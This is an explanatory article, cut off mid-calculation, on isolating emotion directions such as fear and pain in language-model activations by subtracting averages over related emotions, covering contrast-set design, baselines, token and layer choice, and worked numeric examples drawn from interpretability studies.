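# Isolating an emotion direction in a language model's activations by subtracting related emotions

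## Concept directions and why related emotions get mixed into them

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space along which texts that contain a concept, such as fear or pain, score higher than texts that do not. Researchers find one by running both kinds of text through the model, averaging the activations for each kind, and subtracting one average from the other. The method takes little compute and works for concepts as different as honesty, refusal and happiness. Emotions are especially hard to isolate. A frightening story is also unpleasant, tense and full of bad events, and so are many stories about anger or pain, so a direction built from fear texts responds to these shared features too. To isolate the concept they want, called the target concept, researchers subtract the directions for related concepts or project them out, then check what the remaining direction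 responds to.

### Activations, directions and scores

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the running list for a token, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running list is the residual stream. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, write one step as

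$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, the component that brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ from a feed-forward network that works on the token by itself. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer: for instance, the numbers at the word "spider" after layer 10 of a 16-layer model. Attention also lets the last token of a text carry information about everything before it, which is the reason *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives for recording activations there. Other researchers average over many tokens of a text.

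An activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is an arrow in that space. The projection of an activation $h$ onto a direction $d$, $(h \cdot d)/\|d\|$, measures how far the point lies along the arrow. For example, the point (3, 4) has a projection of 3 onto the arrow (1, 0). The projection serves as the text's score on that direction. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of a study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives an example in which a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose in the message increases to dangerous levels, the score on an "afraid" direction rises and the score on a "calm" direction falls.

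Cosine similarity compares two directions without regard to their length:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind Anthropic's summary, reports a high cosine similarity between fear and anxiety and a negative one between joy and sadness.

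Researchers usually compute a direction as the difference in means, which is the average activation on the target texts minus the average on a contrast set of comparison texts. If fear texts average (5, 2) and neutral texts average (1, 2), the direction is (4, 0). Researchers can instead fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to the activations. Tak and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which of 13 emotions the writer of a short personal account had reported. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, accuracy stopped improving noticeably after layer 10 of 16. The weights of a linear probe also define directions, though not always the same ones as the difference in means.

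Steering changes a model's output by adding a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) writes this as $v' = v + \alpha r$, where $v$ is the original activation, $r$ is the difference in means and $\alpha$ is the strength. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) added a sycophancy vector to Llama 2 and asked it about eating nothing but dessert. The model agreed enthusiastically. When they subtracted the vector instead, it warned about sugar and calories.

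AUC (area under the curve) measures how well scores separate two sets of texts. It is the probability that a random target text scores above a random control text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If the fear text scores higher in 90% of pairs of one fear text and one control text, the AUC is 0.9. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) uses AUC to report how well a pain direction separates pain texts from controls.

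### Where the method comes from

Difference directions are older than today's language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and projected the names of occupations onto the result. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. A single pair of words gives a noisy estimate, since "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, so they took ten pairs and extracted the main direction that the differences shared.

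One of their side results is directly relevant to emotions. They built a direction from "softball" and "football", two words with no gender in their definitions, and found "receptionist" and "waitress" near the softball end. They then measured how much of each word's similarity to "softball" disappeared when they removed the gender component from both vectors. The share was 67% for "receptionist", 35% for "waitress", and about zero (−1%) for "pitcher". This suggests that "receptionist" is close to "softball" largely because of gender, while "pitcher" is close because of the sport. The direction between the two sports had also picked up gender, which happened to correlate with them.

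Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied the contrastive idea to the activations of large language models, for concepts that included honesty, morality and emotion. For the emotions they used more than 1,200 short scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote to evoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without naming them. In the activations of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, six clusters formed gradually from layer to layer. Panickssery and colleagues, whose paper others often cite as Rimsky and others, averaged differences over hundreds of prompt pairs:

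$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n) \in D} \big[ a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \big]$$

Here $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$, $p$ is a multiple-choice question, $c_p$ is the answer letter that shows the behaviour, and $c_n$ is the one that does not. The two prompts in a pair are identical up to the final letter, so the subtraction cancels whatever else the question contains.

Such clean pairs are rarely possible for emotions. Making a frightening story neutral requires changing more than a letter, and the rewrite also alters the story's events, wording and intensity. The Tylenol messages come close because they differ only in a number, but a larger dose still makes the situation more dangerous, more urgent and more unpleasant at the same time.

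### What fear shares with other emotions

As an invented example, suppose the activations had only three independent components, for unpleasantness, intensity, and whatever is specific to fear. If neutral texts score zero on all three and fear texts score (2, 2, 1), then the fear direction, which is fear texts minus neutral texts, is (2, 2, 1) and has length 3.

| Average text | Unpleasantness | Intensity | Fear alone | Score on the fear direction |
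|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Anger | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Sadness | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

This direction separates fear texts from neutral texts very well. But an average anger text gets nearly the same score as an average fear text, because eight ninths of the direction's squared length comes from components that the two emotions share. A researcher who compared fear texts only with neutral texts would miss this overlap.

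Related emotions overlap in real activations too, although the components are not labelled. Psychologists commonly describe emotions by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or activating they are), and fear and anger are close on both. Emotions also share appraisals, which are judgements about events. In the scheme that Tak and colleagues use, guilt is unpleasant, like sadness, but people who feel guilty see themselves as the cause, as they do when they feel proud. The same event can also evoke several emotions. In the Claude study, prompts about loss or threat raised scores on both "sad" and "afraid". Related emotions share vocabulary as well. Sofroniew and colleagues found that "trem", the start of "tremble" and "tremor", is among the five output tokens that the "afraid" and "nervous" vectors each promote most.

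The same study examined this overlap in a single model, using vectors for 171 emotion words. Each vector is the average activation on stories about that emotion minus the average over all the emotions. The researchers then ran principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the vectors vary most, then the next such axis at right angles to it, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. Joy, contentment and excitement lay on one side of the first component, and fear, sadness and anger lay on the other.

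Human ratings of valence (pleasantness) and arousal were available for 45 of the words. Positions on the first component correlated with rated valence at r = 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with rated arousal at r = 0.66. Squaring these correlations shows that the first component accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the valence ratings, and the second for a bit less than half of the variation in the arousal ratings.

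Two of the thousands of available axes thus carry 41% of the differences among the 171 emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues had already subtracted the average over all emotions. This removes what the emotions share, but valence runs in opposite directions for joy and fear, so most of it stays in the individual vectors. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups by similarity, "afraid" and "terrified" were in a group of 41 words that also included "disgusted", "embarrassed", "surprised" and "awestruck". They do not find the layout surprising, and suggest that a simple embedding of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might show something similar.

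Related emotions also overlap in models other than Claude. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, mapped emotions in two open models. They trained a classifier for every pair of emotions and treated low accuracy as a sign of overlap. The maps matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

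Their results also suggest that the model represents fear in a way that is partly distinct from other emotions. In Gemma, the classifiers distinguished pairs of emotions with a mean accuracy above 0.9, where chance is 0.5, and the variance was spread over many dimensions, not just two. But Choi and Weber attribute part of the spread to noise. They also trained the classifiers only on texts whose emotion the model had named correctly, about a fifth of the total for Gemma, which probably makes the emotions look more separable than they are. The mean accuracy also includes easy pairs such as joy and anger, so it does not show how well fear can be separated from the emotions most similar to it.

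### Three claims about a direction

Studies of concept directions can claim quite different things, and the evidence for one claim often does little for another.

A direction **detects** a concept if it scores texts with the concept above texts without it. For fear, a high AUC on fearful versus neutral texts is enough to show detection, though even this can fail to carry over to new material. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe for emotions that a speaker feels but may not express. It did well above chance on held-out dialogues of the same kind, but on a large collection of natural documents, its highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content.

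A fear direction is **specific** if it scores fear texts above texts about anger, sadness or pain, not just above neutral ones. Testing this requires a held-out control set, meaning texts about a related concept that were not used to build the direction. Judging by the anger row in the table above, the direction would fail or nearly fail such a test.

A model uses a direction if its processing depends on it, so changing the activation along that direction changes what the model does. High classification accuracy is no evidence of this. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, roughly how pleasant a scenario is. The direction from logistic regression, a standard classifier, was the most accurate, yet strengthening or suppressing it barely changed the model's behaviour. The difference between class means did best across all the tests, which also included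 removing the direction and measuring how much accuracy dropped.

Showing that a vector affects the model's behavior doesn't show that it is specific to one emotion either. In the Claude study, steering with the "blissful" vector made the model prefer the steered activities more, and steering with "hostile" made it prefer them less. But across the emotion vectors, the strength of the link with preference closely followed the emotion's valence, or how pleasant it is (r = 0.76). Some or most of the effect of "blissful" may therefore come from general pleasantness, which many other vectors also contain. When the researchers steered with "desperate" and had the model complete a sentence about how it felt, the words for angry, guilty, afraid and nervous also became more likely. When the sentence was about how an unnamed man felt, steering with an emotion vector generally made the words for other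 emotions less likely, so the effect on those words depends on the prompt.

None of the three claims implies that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, fictional characters and the assistant, so a high score on "afraid" may mean only that the text is about someone's fear. They state that their results do not show subjective experience, and Zou and colleagues likewise present their emotion results as evidence about what the model represents, not as proof that it has emotions. A direction that passed every test for detection, specificity and use would show that the model has a distinct representation of fear and that its output depends on it, but not whether the model experiences fear.

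## Choosing the texts to contrast

A difference in means contains everything that differs on average between the target texts and the contrast set, including differences the researcher didn't intend. The meaning of the direction therefore depends on the contrast set. In the invented example with three components, fear texts minus neutral texts gave (2, 2, 1), which is mostly unpleasantness and intensity. Subtracting anger texts from the same fear texts gives (0, 0, 1), the part specific to fear. Subtracting sadness texts from them gives (0, 3, 1), so a researcher who used this direction to measure fear would mainly be measuring intensity.

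With real texts, researchers have to guess which properties could be mistaken for the target and write controls for them. For the core sentences of *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg required each control to share one property with pain but lack pain itself. The shared property appears on both sides of the subtraction and at least partly cancels, while pain appears on only one side.

### Five kinds of pain and five controls

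Pain is hard to isolate because it has no clear opposite. A person who is not in pain may be calm, cheerful or furious. Writers also tend to convey pain through details such as crying, wounds and hospitals, so a direction built by contrasting texts about pain with ordinary texts might respond to mentions of blood or to the word "divorce".

The core set has 200 sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reanalyses these sentences and quotes "The knife slices into my finger" as an example of physical pain and "The footsteps behind me get closer" as an example of fear. The target side covers five kinds of pain: physical, psychological (grief and loss), social (humiliation and exclusion), moral injury (having to act against one's values) and cognitive (sustained confusion or repeated failure). Tagliabue, Dung and Berg suggest that the last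 two may matter most for language models, which show a robust aversion to failure and to tasks that conflict with their trained values. The variety also helps the subtraction, because a cut finger and a public humiliation have little in common except that both hurt, so the details of each count for less in the average.

The other five categories are the controls.

| Control | What the sentences describe | What they share with pain | What the direction might respond to without them |
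|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Threat without harm, such as footsteps getting closer | Threat | Danger |
| Negative emotion | Mainly anger and disgust | Unpleasant feeling | Any bad feeling |
| Negative world state | Things going badly, such as degradation or taxes | Bad events | Bad news |
| Non-painful bodily sensation | A weighted blanket, sunlight on the skin, clothes against the body | The body | Any physical sensation |
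| Neutral | Plain statements, such as "The train enters the station." | Only the form of the sentence | Sentence form |

Some controls share more than one property with pain. Footsteps in the dark, for example, are threatening, unpleasant and tense. This does little harm, because the extra shared properties cancel too. Properties that appear only in the pain sentences are a bigger problem, and Tagliabue, Dung and Berg list this problem among the limits of their method. For example, the knife sentence describes an injury, but none of the five controls does.

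Shame may be another such property. Humiliation, moral injury and repeated failure give people reasons to think badly of themselves, whereas anger, taxes and sunlight mostly do not. The study's main pain direction promotes the words "shame", "guilt", "worthless", "hurt" and "pain". Tagliabue, Dung and Berg take this as a sign that the models represent pain mainly as emotional suffering, but it could also mean that the controls left shame in the direction. Sentences about mild embarrassment or small failures that do not hurt would help decide between these readings, but the core set has no such category.

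### Wording, grammatical person and the ending

Differences in wording can enter a direction as easily as differences in meaning. If the pain sentences were longer than the controls, for instance, part of the direction would represent length. The study therefore has two versions of the core set. S1 uses a rigid template with matched verbs and length, and only one or two key words change between categories. S2 uses freer, more natural sentences.

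A template removes most differences in grammar and length, but the texts then differ mainly in a few key words, and the direction may reflect those words. The S1 direction promotes physical words such as "torture", "burning" and "excruciating", a narrower vocabulary than that of S2. S1 and S2 cover the same ten categories in different wording, and their directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.61 across the 25 models in the study, so they are related but far from identical. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg use S2 for most of their experiments because it fits their broad definition of pain and depends less on a template.

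Both versions contain some verbal cues. Barenholtz cites an independent review that tried to separate the pain sentences from the controls by surface features such as keywords. The best AUC was 0.73 for S2 and 0.67 for S1.

Both versions also exist in the first and the third person, with "he", "she" or "they" replacing "I" in the third. The goal is to find a representation of pain as something happening "to me", so the third-person sentences are needed to test whether a direction built only from first-person sentences responds just as strongly to someone else's pain.

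Every sentence in the main analyses ends with "I feel:", as in "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Tagliabue, Dung and Berg compared this ending with "I feel" and with no ending at all. The average activations were similar, but "I feel:" separated pain from the controls most clearly at the final token. That token is a colon in every category, so any difference between categories must have come from the earlier words, through attention.

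A drawback of the ending is that it also invites a word for a feeling, so the activation at the colon may partly represent the word the model is about to produce, and not only the situation in the sentence. The directions for fear, negative emotion and sadness use the same ending yet respond differently to later test conversations, which the study gives as its answer to the objection that the ending creates the pain direction. This shows that the ending cannot explain the differences between the directions, but not how much each direction depends on the expected next word. Averaging over all the tokens of a sentence reduces that dependence, and the study also extracts activations this way.

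### Whether to subtract the closest concept

The core set subtracts fear, anger and disgust from pain, but not sadness. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg wrote the negative-emotion control mainly about anger and disgust "to avoid overlap with sadness". So when they call the pain direction distinct from negative emotion, they are using "negative emotion" in a narrower sense than usual.

They wrote a sadness set later and used it only for testing. It contains 100 sentences in each grammatical person about low mood without pain or injury. They added three more held-out control sets at the same stage:

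- Numbness: 100 sentences per person about injuries that explicitly do not hurt, which test whether the direction responds to injury.
- Arousal: 200 sentences per person about intense positive experiences, which test whether it responds to intensity.
- Random content: 200 sentences per person about facts, daily activities and the handling of objects.

Sadness is a good candidate for subtraction because it is the emotion most likely to cause false positives in a pain detector. None of the core controls removes the features that sadness and pain share but fear and anger lack, such as loss or withdrawal. Of all the related concepts, sadness has the largest remaining overlap with the finished pain direction, with a cosine of 0.38. Someone looking for passages about pain in a collection of sad stories would want to reduce that overlap.

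Subtracting sadness may conflict with the study's definition of pain, which includes grief. Many sentences about grief are also sad, so the subtraction would lower their scores too and might shift the direction towards bodily injury. Before looking at any activations, the researcher has to decide, as a matter of definition, whether grief belongs to pain, sadness or both. The later sadness set makes the boundary explicit by describing low mood without pain.

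Subtracting a very close concept also makes the direction noisier. If the average activations for pain and sadness are nearly the same, the difference between them is a short vector, so accidental differences between the two small sets of sentences make up a larger share of it.

Subtracting related emotions also weakens later comparisons with those emotions. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg point out that their pain and fear directions have low similarity partly because the contrast set includes fear sentences. Sadness sentences were not in the set, so low similarity between the pain and sadness directions is better evidence that the model itself distinguishes the two.

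*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) also treats sadness as the related emotion that can be confused with pain. Ferrara added either the pain direction or the sadness direction to the residual stream of three open models while they worked on neutral tasks. A linear probe on the activations then identified which direction had been added, with a balanced accuracy between 98% and 100%. The two directions are therefore easy to distinguish, even though the contrast set never included sadness. This is weak evidence against subtracting sadness, however, because the probe only had to distinguish two fixed vectors, which is possible whenever they point in sufficiently different directions. It did not have to distinguish texts about pain from texts about sadness.

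Whether to subtract sadness depends on what the direction is for. A researcher testing whether a model represents pain separately from sadness should leave sad texts out of the contrast set and use them as a test. Subtracting sadness makes more sense for a detector, where the main worry is false alarms on sad texts. With enough sentences, researchers can build the direction both ways and see which pain texts' scores drop most when sadness is subtracted. If scores drop far more for grief than for physical pain, the subtraction has changed the concept the direction captures as well as removing a confound.

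### How other studies choose their texts

The pain study uses controls chosen for the properties they share with the target. In their study of Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues instead contrast each emotion with the average of all the emotions. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each of 171 emotions on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories if it completed them all. The topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, are the same for every emotion. An afraid character and an angry character therefore face similar situations, so subtracting the average removes most of the topic's effect.

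The prompt forbade the model to use the emotion word "or any direct synonyms of it" and asked it to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. This makes it less likely that the "afraid" direction simply represents the word "afraid". But the ban covers only the target emotion, and one published sample story about desperation mentions the fear on another character's face. The stories also repeat stock physical signs, such as hands that shake or tremble in the samples for "afraid", "angry", "sad" and even "loving".

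Barenholtz makes the related criticism that the ban on emotion words still allows the vocabulary that usually surrounds them. A sample story about desperation never uses the word, but its main character faces arrest, his job is gone and his wife has left him. Static word embeddings can sort such stories by emotion well above chance, so the ban does not rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. Researchers also need to check that the model writing the stories obeyed the ban. An independent replication that gave the same prompt to Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had to discard 493 of 1,300 texts, almost all because they named an emotion.

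When an emotion is contrasted with the average of other emotions, the resulting direction depends on which emotions are in the average. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses GoEmotions, a collection of human-written comments with emotion labels, and contrasts each of eight emotions with the average of the other seven. For fear, the average includes four pleasant emotions (joy, love, excitement and gratitude) and three unpleasant ones (sadness, anger and disgust), so the fear direction probably keeps most of its unpleasantness, as in the Claude study. Adding guilt, shame and grief would make the average more unpleasant, so subtracting it would remove more of the unpleasantness from the fear direction, even with the same fear comments.

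Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, matched their texts more closely. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20 neutral scenarios in each of eight everyday domains, then give each scenario a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome. The three versions share the same participants, time and context, and none of the 480 descriptions contains explicit emotion words. The researchers ran each description through Llama 3.2 3B six times, changing only the emotion the model was instructed to express: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. They then subtracted the average activation of the six runs from each run's activation, which cancels the contribution of the people, place and events.

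Only the instruction differs between the runs, so the resulting direction represents the emotion the model has to express, which may differ from the emotion it recognises in a story. Matching the texts this closely removes accidental differences between them but not what two emotions share, so related emotions remain near each other. By layer 12, the activations for anger lay close to those for disgust, and those for sadness lay close to those for fear.

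Neutral text is a simpler contrast. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeats Anthropic's design on a smaller scale in two open models, with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories. It removes the main patterns of variation in the neutral stories from each emotion's average, but does not subtract the other emotions. The result can therefore still contain whatever the emotional stories share and the neutral ones lack. With only nine stories, one odd story also makes up a ninth of the average, compared with one part in 1,200 in the Claude study. Choi and Weber describe another study that contrasts emotion-labelled GoEmotions comments with neutral ones in Llama and Qwen models. As in the invented example, a fear direction built this way is likely to respond to anger too.

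Some experimenters contrast an emotion with its supposed opposite. One small experiment with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, paired 40 frightening situations with calm ones, all described without emotion words. For example, it paired the edge of a rooftop with the edge of a meadow, and a parking garage at midnight with a living room at sunset. The resulting direction separated frightening from calm situations in ten held-out pairs at every layer, including the first, where the model has done little more than look up the words. But, as with the Tylenol messages, the frightening situations are also more dangerous and unpleasant.

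Another experiment used opposed system prompts, which are general instructions a model receives before the conversation. For each of seven emotions, the experimenters gave Qwen3-14B five prompts to show the emotion and five to show the opposite. Each prompt was used with 20 questions, giving 100 answers on each side. The seven directions were similar, so the experimenters had to remove the parts they shared. As with pain, the opposite of many emotions is also hard to define. The opposite of fear might be calm, courage or indifference, and each would give a different fear direction.

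### Making the choices in order

The first step is to list the concepts that resemble the target or tend to occur with it. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg searched for pain's most common associations in The Pile, a large collection of everyday text. For fear, a list might include anger, sadness, excitement, surprise, physical danger and a racing heart. Separating some of these from fear takes unusual texts, such as one about a calm climber on a cliff, who is in danger but not afraid, or a runner, whose heart races without any threat. The researcher then decides whether to subtract each item, keep it for testing or count it as part of the target.

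The target and control texts should use the same topics, grammatical person, format and ending, and should be about equally long. A keyword classifier is a quick way to check for differences in wording. If it separates the two sets almost perfectly, the direction may represent little more than the keywords it relies on, and the texts need rewriting.

The sets also need to be balanced. Using the same number of sentences per category keeps one control from dominating the average. If the numbers differ, researchers can average each category first and then average the categories, as *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* does. It also helps if each shared property is equally common in the target and control sets. In the pain study's core set, one of the five pain categories and one of the five controls are about the body. Unpleasantness is less balanced, because all five pain categories are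 unpleasant but only three of the controls are. If those three are as unpleasant as the pain sentences, subtracting the average of the controls removes about three fifths of the unpleasantness, and the rest remains unless a later step removes it.

Before building the direction, the researcher should set aside two kinds of text for testing. New texts about the subtracted concepts test whether the subtraction works on text that wasn't used to build the direction. Texts about at least one related concept left out of the contrast set, such as sadness in the pain study, test whether the direction also excludes concepts that were never subtracted. The researcher should split the data by topic or scenario rather than by individual text, because stories about the same topic share much of their vocabulary. Barenholtz, for example, held out a quarter of the story topics and used the same split for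 every emotion. Wang and colleagues built a second set of 480 descriptions for testing, using the same procedure as for the first. A set like this has new scenarios but the same model's writing habits, so text from a different source, preferably human writers, is a harder test.

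## Subtracting averages: what each baseline removes

With the texts chosen, a researcher turns them into a direction in five steps:

1. Run each text through the model and record the residual stream at every layer.
2. Reduce each text to one vector per layer, by taking the activation at one token or by averaging over several.
3. Average these vectors over the target texts, and separately over the contrast set.
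4. Subtract the contrast average, called the baseline, from the target average.
5. Do this for every layer and keep the layer whose direction best separates texts that played no part in building it.

*DISCO* (2025) describes the resulting difference in means as the most frequently used kind of steering vector. *TopoSteer* (2026) mentions as one attraction that the method has no settings to tune. The method also ignores how widely the texts scatter around their averages. If each set of activations formed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, the best linear direction would correct for that scatter and give less weight to dimensions in which texts vary a lot. The plain difference does not correct for scatter, so it relies on the baseline to cancel whatever the researcher does not want.

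### Which token to read

If a text has $T$ tokens, the final-token reading is the activation $h_T$. Averaging from token $m$ onwards gives

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T-m+1}\sum_{t=m}^{T} h_t$$

Sofroniew and colleagues start at the 50th token ($m = 50$), because by then the emotion in a story should be apparent. *The Pain Axis* relies mainly on the final token. Starting at the 50th token would not work there, because a text such as "The train enters the station. I feel:" has far fewer than 50 tokens.

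An average reflects the words throughout the text, whereas a reading at a colon that introduces a reply tends to reflect what the model is about to write. Using eight prompts to Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion scores at the colon just before the assistant's answer correlated with scores during the answer at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The colon after "I feel" is in a similar position.

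Neither of the two readings has been consistently better on other concepts. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored text for environmental, social and governance content. The final token worked best for the environmental task, and taking the largest value in each dimension worked best for the other two. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging better represented a text's language, and attributed this to the last token's sensitivity to position and punctuation. The choice can greatly affect steering. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tested different tokens for 512 concepts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and reported a "massive gap" in how well the vectors steered, with a similar trend for difference in means.

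New texts need to be scored at the same token position used to fit the direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used directions fitted at the last token to score every token of a text. In every case, keeping the highest score gave worse results than reading only the last token. Tokens in the middle of a text have their own averages and scatter, which a direction fitted at the end does not take into account. A direction fitted at a colon is therefore poorly suited to highlighting the frightening passages of a story.

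The choice of which tokens to read activations from also affects which confounds influence the scores. In *The Pain Axis*, sentences about painless injuries score closer to the other controls when the researchers average over tokens. The paper suggests that the injury signal is concentrated near the final token because the model has just read that there is no pain. This explanation is uncertain, since the average includes words before the negation, where the injury should be at least as prominent.

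### Which layer to use

*The Pain Axis* chooses the layer by K-fold cross-validation. With five folds, for example, the researcher splits the sentences into five parts, builds the direction from four, computes the AUC on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test set. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg then build the final vector from all 200 sentences in the core set, which makes the average less noisy but leaves none of those sentences for testing the final vector. Only scores from the held-out folds or from other datasets are therefore a fair test.

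*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses a stricter rule. It scores each layer by how well the emotion directions separate emotions in two datasets, averages each score with those of the two neighbouring layers, and keeps only the worse dataset's result. Part of the score comes from the weaker emotions, so a layer cannot be selected for joy and gratitude alone. Using the worse result also makes a layer less likely to be selected because of a lucky result on one dataset.

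Sofroniew and colleagues mostly use a single layer about two thirds of the way through Claude. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the same method to Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, with 205,200 newly written stories. The equivalent layer in Gemma, which has 46, is layer 31. The exact choice hardly mattered there, because the pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions was almost identical from layer 27 to layer 34 (0.999, where 1 is a perfect match), but it differed more in the first half of the model (about 0.9).

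The two-thirds rule does not suit every model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* correlated the main axis of variation among emotion vectors with human valence ratings at each layer. In Apertus-8B, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the model and exceeded 0.6 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, using stories that Apertus had written, it peaked early, fell to near zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2. A researcher who tested only layer 28 of that model, two-thirds of the way through, would have found little sign of valence on the main axis. Testing every layer takes little extra compute, because one run of the model produces the activations for all of them.

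### Five baselines

Writing $\mu$ for the average activation of a group of texts, the baselines in common use are:

| Baseline | Direction | What cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts | $\mu_{pain} - \mu_{neutral}$ | Format, ending and whatever else neutral text contains |
| One related emotion | $\mu_{pain} - \mu_{fear}$ | Everything that pain and fear have in common |
| A pool of $m$ controls | $\mu_{pain} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\mu_j$ | Each shared property, in proportion to how common it is in the pool |
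| All $k$ emotions | $\mu_e - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\mu_j$ | What the average emotional text contains |
| All $k$ emotions, within each of $G$ scenarios | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\big(h_{g,e} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}h_{g,j}\big)$ | The scenario, and what the average emotional text contains |

The main pain direction in *The Pain Axis* uses the third formula. Written over sentences, with $x_1, \dots, x_{100}$ for the activations of the pain sentences at a given layer and $y_1, \dots, y_{100}$ for those of the controls, it is

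$$v = \frac{1}{100}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i - \sum_{i=1}^{100} y_i\Big)$$

Fear is one of five equally large controls, so it makes up one fifth of the baseline for pain. The study builds its directions for fear, sadness and the other comparison concepts against the neutral category alone. So when it compares pain with fear, the two directions have different baselines.

The fourth formula helps when a concept has no obvious opposite. Activations from almost any text share a large common offset, which would dominate a vector built from the target texts alone. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) removes this offset by subtracting an average, so the researcher needs no texts on an opposite concept. For GPT-J, an older open model, this improved steering at the best layer but not at every layer. Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the average over their 171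 emotions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) subtracts the average of the class averages from its activations.

Some of the recipes differ less than they seem to. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* subtracts the average of the other seven emotions, leaving out the target. But if $\bar{\mu}$ is the average over all $k$ emotions, then

$$\mu_e - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq e}\mu_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(\mu_e - \bar{\mu})$$

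With eight emotions, leaving out the target makes the vector 8/7 as long and does not change where it points.

The same holds for the last formula, which Wang and colleagues use. If every scenario has a run for every emotion, then subtracting within each scenario and averaging the results gives exactly $\mu_e - \bar{\mu}$. The scenarios cancel because every emotion has the same ones, as in the Claude study. Subtracting within scenarios changes the direction only when some runs are missing. For instance, if the model had not expressed fear in any kitchen scenario and those runs were dropped, the plain fear average would contain no kitchens while the baseline did, and "not in a kitchen" would become part of the fear direction. Wang and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model expressed the requested emotion, but nearly 99% of runs qualified, so the two formulas should give almost the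 same directions for their data.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* does not describe subtracting the average emotion. This should make little difference to its valence results, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average anyway. It would matter more if someone used a single vector made with that method to detect fear.

### A worked example with pain and fear

A small invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose activations have three perpendicular axes: negativity, which pain and fear share, a part specific to pain, and a part specific to fear. The average texts are

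- pain = (3, 2, 0)
- fear = (3, 0, 2)
- neutral = (0, 0, 0)

As in the pain study, the comparison direction for fear is fear minus neutral, $f = (3, 0, 2)$, with length $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.61$. An ideal pain direction would lie along the pain-specific axis, $(0, 1, 0)$.

**Against neutral texts**, the pain direction is (3, 2, 0) − (0, 0, 0) = (3, 2, 0), which also has length 3.61. Its cosine with $f$ is

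$$\frac{3 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 2}{3.61 \cdot 3.61} = \frac{9}{13} = 0.69$$

and its cosine with the pain-specific axis is 2 / 3.61 = 0.55.

**Against a pool of half fear and half neutral texts**, the baseline is (1.5, 0, 1). The direction is (3, 2, 0) − (1.5, 0, 1) = (1.5, 2, −1), with length $\sqrt{7.25} \approx 2.69$. Its cosine with $f$ is

$$\frac{1.5 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 0 - 1 \cdot 2}{2.69 \cdot 3.61} = \frac{2.5}{9.71} = 0.26$$

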